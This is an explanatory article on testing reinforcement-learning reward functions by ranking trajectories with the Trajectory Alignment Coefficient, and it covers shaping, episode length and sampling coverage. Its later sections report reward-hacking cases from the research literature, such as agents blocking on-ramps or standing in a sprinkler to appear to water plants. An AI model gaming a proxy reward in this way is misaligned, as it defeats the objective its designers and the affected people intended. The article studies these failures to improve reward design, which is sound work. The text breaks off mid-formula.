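# Choosing Which and How Many Trajectories to Rank When Evaluating a Reward Function

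## Testing a reward function by ranking trajectories

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after every step, and the reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. People write this rule or fit it to data, and mistakes in it can do serious harm because the agent learns whatever behaviour earns the most reward, even if nobody intended it. One way to look for mistakes is to have a person rank a set of recorded behaviours from best to worst and see whether the reward function puts them in the same order. This check takes little compute because no agent has to be trained, but its result depends on which behaviours are in the set and how many there are.

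### States, returns and trajectories

A car driving itself to the office is in some *state* at each moment, described by things such as its position and speed and the positions of the vehicles around it. It takes an *action*, such as braking or turning the wheel, and ends up in a new state. Its *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of taking each available action in each state. The *reward function* assigns a number to each combination of old state, action and new state. A designer might subtract 1 for every minute on the road and add 10 on arrival.

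A *trajectory* is one whole drive, the sequence of states and actions from a start state to an end or a cut-off. Its *return* is the sum of the rewards along the way, with later rewards usually counting for less. The *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much less. For a trajectory τ with successive rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the return is

G(τ) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

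Two minutes of driving followed by arrival give the rewards −1, −1 and 10. Without discounting (γ = 1), the return is 8. With γ = 0.9, it is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2.

A policy will not produce the same drive every morning, because traffic varies and the policy itself may involve chance. Instead, it produces a *trajectory distribution*, a set of possible trajectories with a probability for each. The value of a distribution is its expected return, which we calculate by multiplying each trajectory's return by its probability and adding the results. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return.

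### Training an agent and watching it

The usual way to test a reward function is to train an agent on it and look at what the agent does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues call this the "rollout method" in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), where a rollout is a trajectory that the trained policy produces. If the behaviour looks wrong, the designer adjusts the reward function and trains again. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward function by this kind of trial and error.

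The method is slow. In the racing game used in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), training a production-level agent takes about ten days on one high-end graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Training an agent on each of twenty candidate reward functions would take more than six months on the same equipment.

Testing a reward function by training an agent on it can also reject a good function or accept a bad one. A good reward function fails the test when the learning algorithm cannot learn from it. Booth and colleagues showed this in Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, thirst returns at random, and the true measure of success is the number of steps the agent spends without hunger. A reward function here assigns a number to each of the four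 combinations of hunger and thirst. One such function gave −0.1 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.2 for being only hungry, 0.5 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Booth and colleagues had already established that its best policy is the right one in the easy layouts of the grid. Agents that learned from it with DDQN collected a mean true score of 232,055 over the course of training. With A2C, another standard algorithm, the mean was 107 and the agents never learned the task, so a designer using A2C would have rejected the reward function.

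The same researchers found this problem in a broader test. They took 107 reward functions that experts had written by hand, trained agents on each with four algorithms, and ranked the reward functions by the results. The rankings from different algorithms agreed little, with rank correlations from −0.08 to 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The test therefore largely measures how well a reward function suits the algorithm.

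Watching a trained agent does not reveal a reward function's errors if they concern states the agent does not visit. Gleave and colleagues give an example in which an agent can reach three states, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward function ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, and an observer finds nothing wrong. When the agent moves to a setting where A is out of reach, it goes to C, the state the user likes least. Comparing the two rankings would have revealed the error in the order of B and C, which no amount of watching could reveal while A was available.

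The same paper gives a less artificial example with two reward functions for a grid with a cliff edge. When every move succeeds, both lead to the same route, so an observer can't tell them apart by watching trained agents. When the ground is slippery and the agent may slide sideways, the best routes differ, because under one of the reward functions it is worth taking a small penalty to walk further from the edge.

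Experts make mistakes of this kind when they write reward functions by hand. Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to design a reward function for Hungry-Thirsty that would work wherever the food and water were. They then computed an approximately optimal policy for each function using value iteration, a planning method that involves no trial and error, so luck in training did not affect the results. The reward functions led to the right behaviour in 83% of cases when food and water were in adjacent corners, and in 47% when they were in opposite corners. One participant's function gave a reward of 0.5 for each step the agent was hungry but not thirsty. In the harder layout, the best policy for that function keeps the agent in that state forever, which testing only on an easy layout would not have revealed.

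### Comparing orders instead

People find it hard to put a number on how good a drive is, but they can often say which of two drives is better. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) built a test on this in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. Without any training, they calculate the returns of two trajectories that any reasonable person would rank in the same order, then check whether the better trajectory has the higher return. They compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine published reward functions for autonomous driving for which both returns could be calculated, seven gave the crash the higher return.

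A single pair ranked in the wrong order proves that a reward function has a flaw, but Knox and colleagues point out that it does not by itself measure how serious the flaw is. It also does not help a designer choose between two imperfect reward functions, which requires a score over many pairs. The workshop paper *Analyzing Reward Functions via Trajectory Alignment* proposed such a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), and Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) developed it in full in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*.

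The *candidate reward* is the reward function under test, and the *evaluation set* is the set of trajectories or pairs used to test it. The *reference ranking* is the order we check the candidate against. It usually comes from a person, but it can also come from a model or a known true reward. In the racing work of Ma and colleagues, for instance, a vision-language model compared footage of two agents and judged which had driven better.

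For every pair in the evaluation set, one notes the order in the reference ranking and the order that the candidate reward gives through its returns. The score is then

TAC = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)]

- P is the number of concordant pairs, those that both rankings put in the same order.
- Q is the number of discordant pairs, those that the rankings put in opposite orders.
- X₀ is the number of pairs that are tied only under the candidate reward, which gives both members the same return while the person has a preference.
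- Y₀ is the number of pairs that are tied only in the reference ranking, because the person is indifferent while the returns differ.

This is Kendall's tau-b, a standard statistic. It runs from −1, where the candidate reward reverses every preference, to 1, where it reproduces every one. Without ties, the denominator is the number of pairs, and the score is the share of pairs in agreement minus the share in disagreement. A score of 0 then means that the candidate reward matches the person's preference on half the pairs, as random guessing would on average. Ma and colleagues used this simpler version, which leaves ties out.

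A one-sided tie lowers the score, but less than a reversal does. Suppose the person has a preference in each of six pairs, and the candidate reward agrees on five and gives equal returns in the sixth. Then P = 5, Q = 0, X₀ = 1 and Y₀ = 0, and the score is 5/√(5 × 6), or about 0.91. If the candidate reward had reversed the sixth pair, the score would have been about 0.67. The formula leaves out pairs that are tied in both rankings. A candidate reward that gives every trajectory the same return has no score, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. This can happen when a candidate rewards only success and every trajectory in the set is a failure.

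The ranking need not be complete, because the formula works on pairs. Suppose a person has judged the first and second of three trajectories to be better than the third, but has never compared the first with the second. The evaluation set then holds two pairs instead of three. If the candidate reward orders one pair as the person did and reverses the other, P and Q are both 1 and the score is 0. Skipping comparisons is useful because the number of pairs grows quickly. With n trajectories there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 12 trajectories make 66. In a later study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), an expert judged 148 separate pairs of video clips, with no overall ranking.

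### A worked example

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the calculation with three trajectories in a driving task: the car drives safely to its destination, stays parked, or crashes. The candidate reward gives them returns of 10, 0 and −50, respectively. They also include a trajectory distribution in which the car succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10%. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4.

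By return, then, the order is success (10), the mix (4), parked (0), crash (−50). A person would probably rather leave the car parked than accept one chance in ten of a crash, which puts parked above the mix. Four items make six pairs:

| Pair | Higher return | Person's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success and mix | Success | Success | Concordant |
| Success and parked | Success | Success | Concordant |
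| Success and crash | Success | Success | Concordant |
| Mix and parked | Mix | Parked | Discordant |
| Mix and crash | Mix | Mix | Concordant |
| Parked and crash | Parked | Parked | Concordant |

With P = 5, Q = 1 and no ties, the score is (5 − 1)/√(6 × 6) = 4/6, or about 0.67.

If the mix is left out, only success, parked and crash remain, all three pairs agree, and the same candidate reward scores a perfect 1. The reward penalizes a crash too lightly, but the three plain trajectories cannot reveal this because a crash ranks last whether its return is −50 or −5,000. Adding the mix reveals the fault because its expected return depends on the size of the penalty. If a crash returned −100, the mix would be worth 9 − 10 = −1, parked would rank above it, and the score would rise to 1. That score would hold only for this evaluation set. Under the same penalty, a mix with a 5% chance of a crash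 would be worth 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 and rank above parked, so the pair would be discordant for anyone who would still rather leave the car parked.

Knox and colleagues introduced the use of a gamble to test a reward function, calculating how much risk the function tolerates. They find the probability of success at which driving and staying parked have equal value. With returns of 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash, this probability is 5/6, so the candidate reward favours driving as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. Of the nine published reward functions they could examine, even the strictest would favour driving in a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Two of the nine ranked the parked car above the crash, so they would have passed a test on plain trajectories alone.

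### The two choices left open

Once a reference ranking exists, the score takes almost no time to compute. In the 2026 study by Muslimani and colleagues, practitioners tuning a reward function saw a new score after every change, and they made 44 changes on average. Researchers also use TAC to report results when training is impractical. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, evaluated reward functions for pandemic rules, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, tasks in which a single trajectory can run to thousands of steps. They chose TAC because training any policy on these tasks takes a lot of computation and finding the best one is intractable. They also wanted a measure that reflects the order of all the trajectories, whereas a trained policy's performance reflects only those at the top. They say the evaluation set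 must be "sufficiently large and diverse", and they used one with 500 trajectories.

Whoever runs the test must decide which trajectories to rank and how many, because the formula does not specify what counts as large or diverse enough. Muslimani and colleagues offer heuristics for both decisions. They advise picking trajectories that show qualitatively different behaviour, for example from agents partly trained on different reward functions. They note that more trajectories give a clearer picture but that people cannot rank very many, and they report that in Hungry-Thirsty the scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with the scores from 1,200.

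No theorem supports either piece of advice. The paper's theorems concern changes to a reward function that leave its score the same, such as multiplying all rewards by a positive number. Potential-based shaping, which adds differences of a state potential and leaves the best policy unchanged, also preserves the score if the two members of each pair share the same distribution of start states. None of these results bounds the gap between the score on a small evaluation set and the score on a much larger one.

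## What makes trajectories comparable

A candidate reward can give one recorded drive a higher return than another for reasons that have little to do with the driving. The first recording may have started closer to the office, ended at a more favorable moment or run for longer. If the person ranking the drives ignores these differences, the score reflects both faults in the reward function and differences in how the drives were recorded. To avoid this, both drives in each pair need to start alike, and the test has to treat their endings and lengths as training would. Even a set that meets these conditions misses some errors if it contains only single trajectories, because ranking them does not show how the reward function weighs risk.

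### Shaping and the starting point

The case for a shared start comes from reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide an agent while it learns. A designer might pay a car for every metre it gets closer to the office. Careless bonuses change what the agent learns, but Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a kind that does not. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as minus the distance to the office. The designer then adds the discounted potential of the new state to each reward and subtracts the potential of the old one:

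r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. Apart from multiplying rewards by a positive number or adding a constant, it is the only change that preserves the best policy without further assumptions about the environment.

A reward function and its shaped version therefore set the agent the same task, and a test should give them the same score. To see when it does, we can add up what shaping contributes to the return over three steps, from the first state s₀ to s₃:

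- The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀).
- The second step, discounted once, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁).
- The third step, discounted twice, adds γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂).

The terms for s₁ and s₂ cancel, which leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). The same thing happens over any number of steps T:

G′(τ) = G(τ) + γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If the trajectory never ends and γ is below 1, γᵀ shrinks towards zero, so the potential of the last state no longer affects the return. Shaping then only subtracts the potential of the first state from the return. For a trajectory distribution, it subtracts the average potential of the start states from the expected return. If two distributions have the same start-state distribution (the same probability of starting in each state), their expected returns change by the same amount, so their order stays the same.

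When the start-state distributions differ, there is always a potential that reverses the order. Muslimani and colleagues prove this by constructing one that is high in every state where the higher-ranked distribution is more likely to start, and zero in all others. Suppose distribution A starts on the motorway with probability 0.8 and in town with probability 0.2, while B starts in either place with probability 0.5, and A's expected return is 3 higher. Let the motorway have potential 11 and the town 0. Shaping lowers A's expected return by 0.8 × 11 = 8.8 and B's by 0.5 × 11 = 5.5, so A's lead of 3 becomes a deficit of 0.3, even though the best policy stays the same.

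They prove that with an infinite horizon, meaning trajectories that never end, every potential preserves the order of two trajectory distributions if and only if the two distributions share a start-state distribution. They conclude that TAC is invariant to potential-based shaping if and only if the two members of each compared pair share a start-state distribution, which may differ from pair to pair. The "only if" refers to guaranteed invariance, since the score can sometimes stay the same without a shared start-state distribution if two reversed pairs offset each other.

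An experiment by Gleave and colleagues indicates how large the effect can be. They compared two equivalent reward functions for an object that moves along a line towards a target. One rewards being at the target, and the other adds potential-based shaping to that reward. They correlated the two functions' returns on the same trajectories and converted the result to a distance, where 0 means perfect agreement. The distance should have been 0 but was 0.56, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37. They attribute this to the random starting states. Their measure uses the sizes of the returns, whereas TAC uses only their order, but unequal starting states distort the returns that both measures use.

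### Recordings that stop

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added. Recorded trajectories end, so no later step subtracts the potential added by the last one, and the term γᵀΦ(last state) stays in the return.

Shaping can reverse the order of two drives even when they start in the same state. Suppose both start in a state with potential 0 and have undiscounted returns of 5 and 4. If the first ends in a state with potential 0 and the second in a state with potential 2, their shaped returns are 5 and 6.

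Discounting removes the problem only when trajectories are long. In the Hungry-Thirsty experiments, Muslimani and colleagues ended each episode after 200 steps and trained agents with a discount factor of 0.99. At that length, about 13% of the last state's potential (0.99²⁰⁰) would remain in the discounted return. If two trajectories ended in states whose potentials differed by 10, the difference between their returns would shift by about 1.3. A trajectory would need 459 steps to bring the remainder below 1%. This probably did little harm in that study, because the candidate rewards were tables of four numbers with no terms for approaching food or water. It could matter a great deal for a candidate that rewards the agent for getting closer to a goal.

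*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that the potential left over at the final state can also mislead an agent in training. In its example, an agent chooses between two final states. The first gives a reward of 100 and has potential 10, and the second gives no reward and has potential 1,000. With shaping, the agent receives 100 + 10γ for entering the first and 1,000γ for entering the second, so it prefers the second whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

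His remedy is to set the potential to zero in the state where a trajectory stops, even if a step limit cut it off there. The same state can keep its usual potential in trajectories that pass through it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives zero potential at the end of a trajectory as the standard condition, and adds that designers must impose it explicitly when the potential is learned from data.

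*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that, in tasks that reward only reaching a goal, removing the end potentials gives all trajectories that miss the goal the same return. This is a drawback for training, because the agent gets less guidance, but a test needs it, because the unshaped reward also gives all failures the same return. If the end potentials stayed in, the shaped reward would rank failures by how close they came to the goal. A person might well rank them that way too, and the shaped reward would then score higher than the unshaped one, although both describe the same task.

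A tester can apply the remedy only if they know which part of the reward is shaping, and often they don't. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox reports on eight papers whose reward functions for autonomous driving included shaping, none of which explicitly separated it from the true reward. Otherwise, the tester can compare only trajectories that end in the same state after the same number of steps, which makes the leftover identical for both, or use recordings long enough for discounting to shrink the leftover.

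A cut-off can also affect the person's ranking. If a clip stops while a car is heading for a wall at full speed, most people will judge it by the crash they expect, but the return includes only the rewards up to the last frame.

### Episodes of different length

Adding a constant to every reward can reorder trajectories that differ in length. For example, the commuter's reward is −1 for every minute on the road and 10 on arrival. A two-minute trip has three rewards and a return of 8, and a six-minute trip has seven rewards and a return of 4. If the designer adds 2 to every reward, the short trip gains 6 and the long one gains 14. Their returns become 14 and 18, so the slower trip now ranks first.

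With an infinite horizon, adding a constant β to every reward can't change how trajectories rank, because it adds β/(1 − γ) to every return, as Muslimani and colleagues show. That is 100β when γ is 0.99. Over T steps the constant adds only β(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), or about 39β for a 50-step recording and 87β for a 200-step one. Shaping leaves the same kind of extra term in the return, since Gleave and colleagues note that adding a constant has the same effect as shaping with an equal potential in every state. According to Knox, a constant leaves the best policies unchanged if all possible trajectories from each state have the same length. Most tasks in which reaching a goal or failing ends the episode don't meet this condition.

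The reordering may be a problem with the test or with the reward function, depending on why the recordings differ in length. If arrival ends the episode, an agent that earns an extra 2 per minute does better by arriving late, so the reordering exposes a real fault in the reward function and the score should fall. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer trajectories or delayed endings. If the task goes on and somebody stopped one recording earlier, the reordering is an artefact of the test. Testers should therefore keep real endings and make arbitrary cuts at the same step in every recording.

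In their racing work, Ma and colleagues used the average reward per step instead of the return because their recordings were segments of varying length and because a race is so long that it resembles a task without an end. With averages, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change how trajectories compare. The two commutes have average rewards of about 2.67 and 0.57, and adding 2 to every reward raises both averages by 2.

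But an average can hide the fault just described. With the bonus added, the quick commute still has the higher average, but an agent trained on the total would learn to arrive late. Averages and totals can also disagree without a bonus. Three steps that earn 2 each have a higher average than ten steps that earn 1 each, but a lower total (6 versus 10). Averaging is reasonable for a long race, but I would not use it for a task whose end the agent can delay.

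### Errors that single trajectories cannot reveal

Even when all recordings start in the same state and end properly, ranking them tests only the order of their returns, and very different reward functions can produce the same order. In the driving example, a crash ranks last whether it returns −50 or −200.

The mix of 90% success and 10% crash ranks above the parked car, which is worth 0, under the lighter penalty and below it under the heavier one. The mix is worth 9 − 5 = 4 under the lighter penalty and 9 − 20 = −11 under the heavier one. Without the mix in the set, both versions of the reward score a perfect 1.

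With the lighter penalty, driving and staying parked have equal value when the probability of success is 5/6, or about 83%. The heavier penalty raises that probability to 20/21, or about 95%. The two versions disagree only about mixes whose probability of success is between these figures. If half of all trips end in a crash, both versions rank the mix below the parked car, and if one in a hundred does, both rank it above. The most useful mixes are therefore close to the point where the person would change their mind.

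These errors matter because training maximizes expected return. An agent in traffic usually chooses between policies that make success or a crash more or less likely, and rarely between a certain success and a certain crash. Knox therefore calls a reward function perfectly aligned when it ranks distributions over outcomes the same way the human stakeholder does. Muslimani and colleagues also define TAC for trajectory distributions, with single trajectories as a special case, but all 12 items ranked in their user study were single trajectories.

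One reason may be that people can't watch a distribution directly. A tester can describe it in words, or show people a batch of recordings from one policy and ask them to judge the whole batch. Small batches are unreliable. If a policy crashes in 10% of its trips, a batch of ten recordings has a 35% chance of containing no crash.

### Fixed starts, groups and their cost

Hungry-Thirsty normally places the agent at random in each episode and puts the food and water in random corners for each run. For the trajectories they ranked, Muslimani and colleagues fixed all of these positions. The agent always started in the corner with the water, and the food was in an adjacent corner. They explain that TAC is invariant to shaping only if the start state is fixed. But their theorem would also have allowed several starts and layouts, as long as only trajectories with the same start and layout were compared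 with each other.

Adjacent corners are the easier arrangement, so a ranking restricted to them leaves out the layouts in which Booth and colleagues found that hand-written reward functions fail most often.

Ma and colleagues ran all their experiments with one car on one track, which removes two large sources of variation but provides no evidence about other cars or tracks.

Muslimani and colleagues (2026) used the same racing game with 19 cars and grouped the recordings instead. To learn reward functions for aggressive and timid driving, they collected 79 usable races in which the agent started last and chased 19 opponents. They sorted the races into small groups that shared a car type and an opponent type, either the game's built-in drivers or copies of the agent. Experts then watched the videos and ranked each group from most aggressive to most timid. The grouping was meant to make the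 ranking easier, but it also prevents differences between cars from being mistaken for differences in driving style.

This produced 118 of the 3,081 pairs that 79 trajectories could form, or about 4%. None of them compares one type of car with another, so a candidate reward could add a large fixed bonus to the return of every race in one type of car without changing its score.

For a separate task, driving alone as fast as possible, the same researchers drew random sets of five from 56 recordings made with the 19 cars, without grouping by car, and ranked each set automatically by lap time. This gave 1,429 of the 1,540 possible pairs, or 93%. However, lap time reflects the car as well as the driving, so a powerful car driven badly can rank above a weak car driven well. If the type of car counts as part of the state, many of these pairs have different start states, and the shaping theorem's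 guarantee does not cover them.

Requiring equal lengths can also be a problem, because it may exclude episodes that end early, including crashes. Every such restriction narrows coverage, the range of states and actions in the evaluation set. Comparing trajectories within each of several starting points recovers some coverage but gives fewer pairs for the same number of recordings. Twelve trajectories from one start form 66 pairs, while four from each of three starts form 18.

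## What a narrow sample can hide

Narrow coverage can hide faults. Muslimani and colleagues warn that if all the trajectories come from one region of the state and action space, the test may miss errors in the reward function elsewhere. The argument behind this warning has three premises:

- The score depends only on the returns of the trajectories in the evaluation set, so it puts no limit on what the candidate reward pays for other behaviour.
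- Many reward functions rank a given set of trajectories identically but rank other trajectories differently.
- Training moves the agent towards whatever behaviour the candidate reward pays most for, and the evaluation set may contain nothing like it.

If all three premises hold, a candidate reward can get a perfect score and still lead an agent to behave badly. The premise about the score follows from the formula for TAC. How often reward functions diverge outside the sampled trajectories, and how far training takes an agent from those trajectories, depend on the task.

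### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot delivers parcels, and its true return is the number of deliveries minus 10 for every person it endangers. The candidate reward counts only deliveries. A tester ranks 12 trajectories with 1 to 12 deliveries, and the robot endangers nobody in any of them. The candidate return equals the true return for each trajectory, so all 66 pairs are concordant and the TAC is 1.

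The tester then adds a trajectory with 13 deliveries in which the robot endangers two people. Its candidate return of 13 is the highest in the set, and its true return of 13 − 20 = −7 is the lowest. It forms 12 new pairs, all discordant:

TAC = (66 − 12) / 78 ≈ 0.69

If these 13 trajectories are the robot's only options, an agent trained on the candidate reward will seek the dangerous one. Regret is the true return lost by following the policy that is best under the candidate reward. The best harmless trajectory has a true return of 12, so the regret here is 19.

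The score drops this far only because the set is small. Suppose there are 1,200 harmless trajectories, with 1 to 1,200 deliveries, and the tester adds one with 1,201 deliveries that endangers 121 people. The new trajectory again has the highest candidate return and the lowest true return, 1,201 − 1,210 = −9. The harmless trajectories form 719,400 concordant pairs and the new one adds 1,200 discordant pairs, so the score is (719,400 − 1,200)/720,600, or about 0.997. In general, adding one such trajectory to n harmless ones gives a score of (n − 3)/(n + 1), which gets closer to 1 as n grows, even though the agent would still choose the most dangerous behaviour in the set.

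Using the sizes of the returns instead of their order doesn't solve the problem. The Pearson correlation between the true and candidate returns is 0.26 in the small set and 0.995 in the large one.

Changing the mix of trajectories affects the score far more than adding more of the same kind. One set might contain six harmless trajectories with 1 to 6 deliveries, and six trajectories that each endanger two people, with 7 to 12 deliveries. Of the 66 pairs, 30 are concordant and 36 discordant, so the score is about −0.09. The same candidate reward scores 1 on a different set of 12 trajectories.

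### Different rewards, same ranking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, prove that almost every imperfect reward function has a similar weakness. They call two reward functions *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the functions have a discordant pair in that set, meaning two policies that they rank in opposite orders. When the set contains all policies, including those that choose their actions partly by chance, a candidate reward that ranks policies differently from the true reward must reverse at least one pair, unless one of the two rewards values all policies the same.

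This follows from how expected return can be calculated. We multiply the reward for each state-action pair by the discounted number of times the policy is expected to visit that pair, then add the results. If two reward functions weight the visits differently, some small change in the policy's visits will raise one expected return and lower the other.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned, and the candidate rewards only the attic. The robot can clean eight sets of rooms, which form 28 pairs. Only one pair is discordant, because the candidate ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together, while the true reward ranks them the other way. A tester whose sample omits either of those two sets will find no reversal.

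If the candidate rewards cleaning the attic and cleaning the bedroom, none of the 28 pairs is discordant. But a reversal appears once the robot's choices can be random. The candidate assigns 0.5 to a robot that cleans the attic half the time and nothing otherwise, and 0 to one that always cleans only the kitchen. Their true values are 0.5 and 1.

Skalse and colleagues show that the problem remains even if we consider only good policies, on the assumption that training will discard the bad ones. Their theorem also holds for the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best one, and for the set of all nearly deterministic policies.

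For finite sets of policies, by contrast, they prove that some reward function ranks the policies differently from the true reward without reversing any pair. It does this by giving equal value to policies that the true reward separates, or by separating policies that the true reward values equally. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem's conditions, adding that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The original version fails, for example, for a set of two policies, because two reward functions that each have a preference between them either agree completely or reverse the pair.

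According to an Alignment Forum post about the paper *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, the finite result relies on making a small change to a reward function and is unlikely to help much in practice. For a tester, the result is mainly a warning that, because every evaluation set is finite, a set with no discordant pairs doesn't rule out reversals outside it.

These theorems show that reversals exist, but not that an agent will find them or that they do much harm. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict because it counts a reversal even when the candidate reward assigns little reward to the better behaviour. They also point out that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They suggest that future work weigh reversals by how likely the policies are to arise in training. TAC already weighs reversals by how often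 the sampling distribution produces them, so its score is most informative when that distribution resembles what training will produce.

### Do simple rewards generalise?

The coverage argument may matter less for a simple reward function, which has little room for hidden faults. In Hungry-Thirsty, for example, the candidate reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, and the agent's position on the grid doesn't affect the reward. If the trajectories differ enough in how long the agent spends in each combination, ranking them tests the whole reward function, including the rewards it gives on squares the agent never visited. This may partly explain why 12 trajectories approximated 1,200 in that task. It would be risky to expect the same from a neural network with thousands of parameters.

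The reply also depends on the person's preferences being simple in the same way. The delivery robot's candidate reward is very simple and generalises predictably, because it gives 1 per delivery everywhere. But it ignores danger to people, which the person also cares about and which never varies in the harmless sample. When no trajectory endangers anyone, the ranking is the same whether the true penalty for endangering a person is 0, 10 or 1,000. The sample has to vary in everything the person cares about, by enough to change the ranking.

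Optimizing a reward function that includes only some of the features a person cares about can make the true reward arbitrarily low, under certain assumptions about diminishing returns and rising costs. Skalse and colleagues cite this result from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. If the candidate reward is a short formula, a tester can read it and notice that it leaves out people, but a tester can't check a neural network this way.

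Learned reward functions can also fail on behaviour unlike what they were trained on. Gleave and colleagues found this in PointMaze, a simulated task in which an agent must move around a wall to reach a goal. They used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns a reward function from expert demonstrations while training a policy. The policies trained by two versions of AIRL achieved true returns of −5.43 and −5.05, close to the −5.19 of agents trained on the true reward. But agents trained from scratch on the same two learned reward functions achieved only −27.3 and −30.7. They suggest that the reward functions were reasonable on the transitions (single steps from one state to the next) that the original policies took, but not on those the new agents took.

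### Where training takes the agent

A reward function can look sound on ordinary behaviour because its designer had ordinary behaviour in mind. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base their definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies* on this idea. They consider rewards that correlate with the true reward on the states and actions visited by a *base policy*, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on one of these rewards achieves a lower true return than the base policy.

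One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few automated cars help to regulate the flow of human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the candidate reward is average speed. In ordinary driving, commuting time falls as average speed rises. But an agent trained on average speed learns to block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moves freely while cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers rarely block ramps this way, so recordings of their driving would contain almost no examples of it.

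The same thing happened in the other four environments:

- In a pandemic simulation, the candidate leaves out the political cost of certain decisions.
- In a diabetes simulation, the candidate gives priority to saving money on insulin.
- In a language-model task, a small reward model serves as the candidate and a larger, more robust one stands in for the true reward.
- In a grid where a robot waters tomatoes, the candidate also pays it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the plants appear watered.

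Median true returns over five training runs were as follows.

| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the candidate | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

In every case, the candidate reward correlated with the true reward under the base policy. But these cases don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers chose environments that earlier work had used as examples of reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues cite a broader study by Pan and colleagues, in which optimizing hand-built faulty reward functions led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

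Training often fails to find the behaviour with the highest reward. Skalse and colleagues argue that designers can't rely on this, because an agent can also improve suddenly. They mention an agent controlling a simulated running robot that discovered a cartwheeling motion and outperformed its earlier behaviour by so much that it broke the simulator. In other experiments they cite, the true reward first rose along with the candidate reward and then collapsed. Trajectories from early in training can therefore make a faulty reward function look good.

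Designers can also keep the agent close to the behaviour they have tested. Laidlaw and colleagues did this by penalizing the agent for visiting states and actions that are rare under the base policy. The agents did better than the base policy in all five environments. In traffic, for example, the true return was −1.15 thousand, compared with −2.28 thousand for the base policy. These results use the best penalty strength for each environment, which a designer would find hard to identify without the true reward.

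A very small set of policies can be enough if it contains the right ones. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies Skalse and colleagues' definition to just two policies, the best one for its repaired reward function and a reference policy, and proves that the pair is not discordant. The guarantee covers only these two policies, but the first is the one a fully trained agent would follow. Testers can rarely do this, because finding the best policy for a reward function usually requires the training that the test is meant to avoid.

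### From coverage to regret

Gleave and colleagues prove a theorem that links coverage to regret for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a measure that compares a candidate reward with a known true reward. EPIC needs numerical rewards from both functions, so a tester who has only a person's ranking can't use it. EPIC compares rewards on single transitions, which the tester draws from a *coverage distribution*, the counterpart of the sampling distribution for trajectories.

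EPIC first removes the effect of potential-based shaping by replacing each reward with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capitals S, A and S′ stand for randomly drawn states and actions, and E is the average over them. Suppose shaping adds γΦ(s′) to the reward for entering state s′. It also lowers every reward for leaving s′ by Φ(s′), so the first term in the brackets falls by γΦ(s′), which cancels the addition. The second term likewise cancels the shaping for the old state s, and the third removes what is left. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over the coverage distribution and converts it to a distance, D = √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfect correlation and 1 for perfect negative correlation.

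The theorem states that

regret ≤ 16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ)

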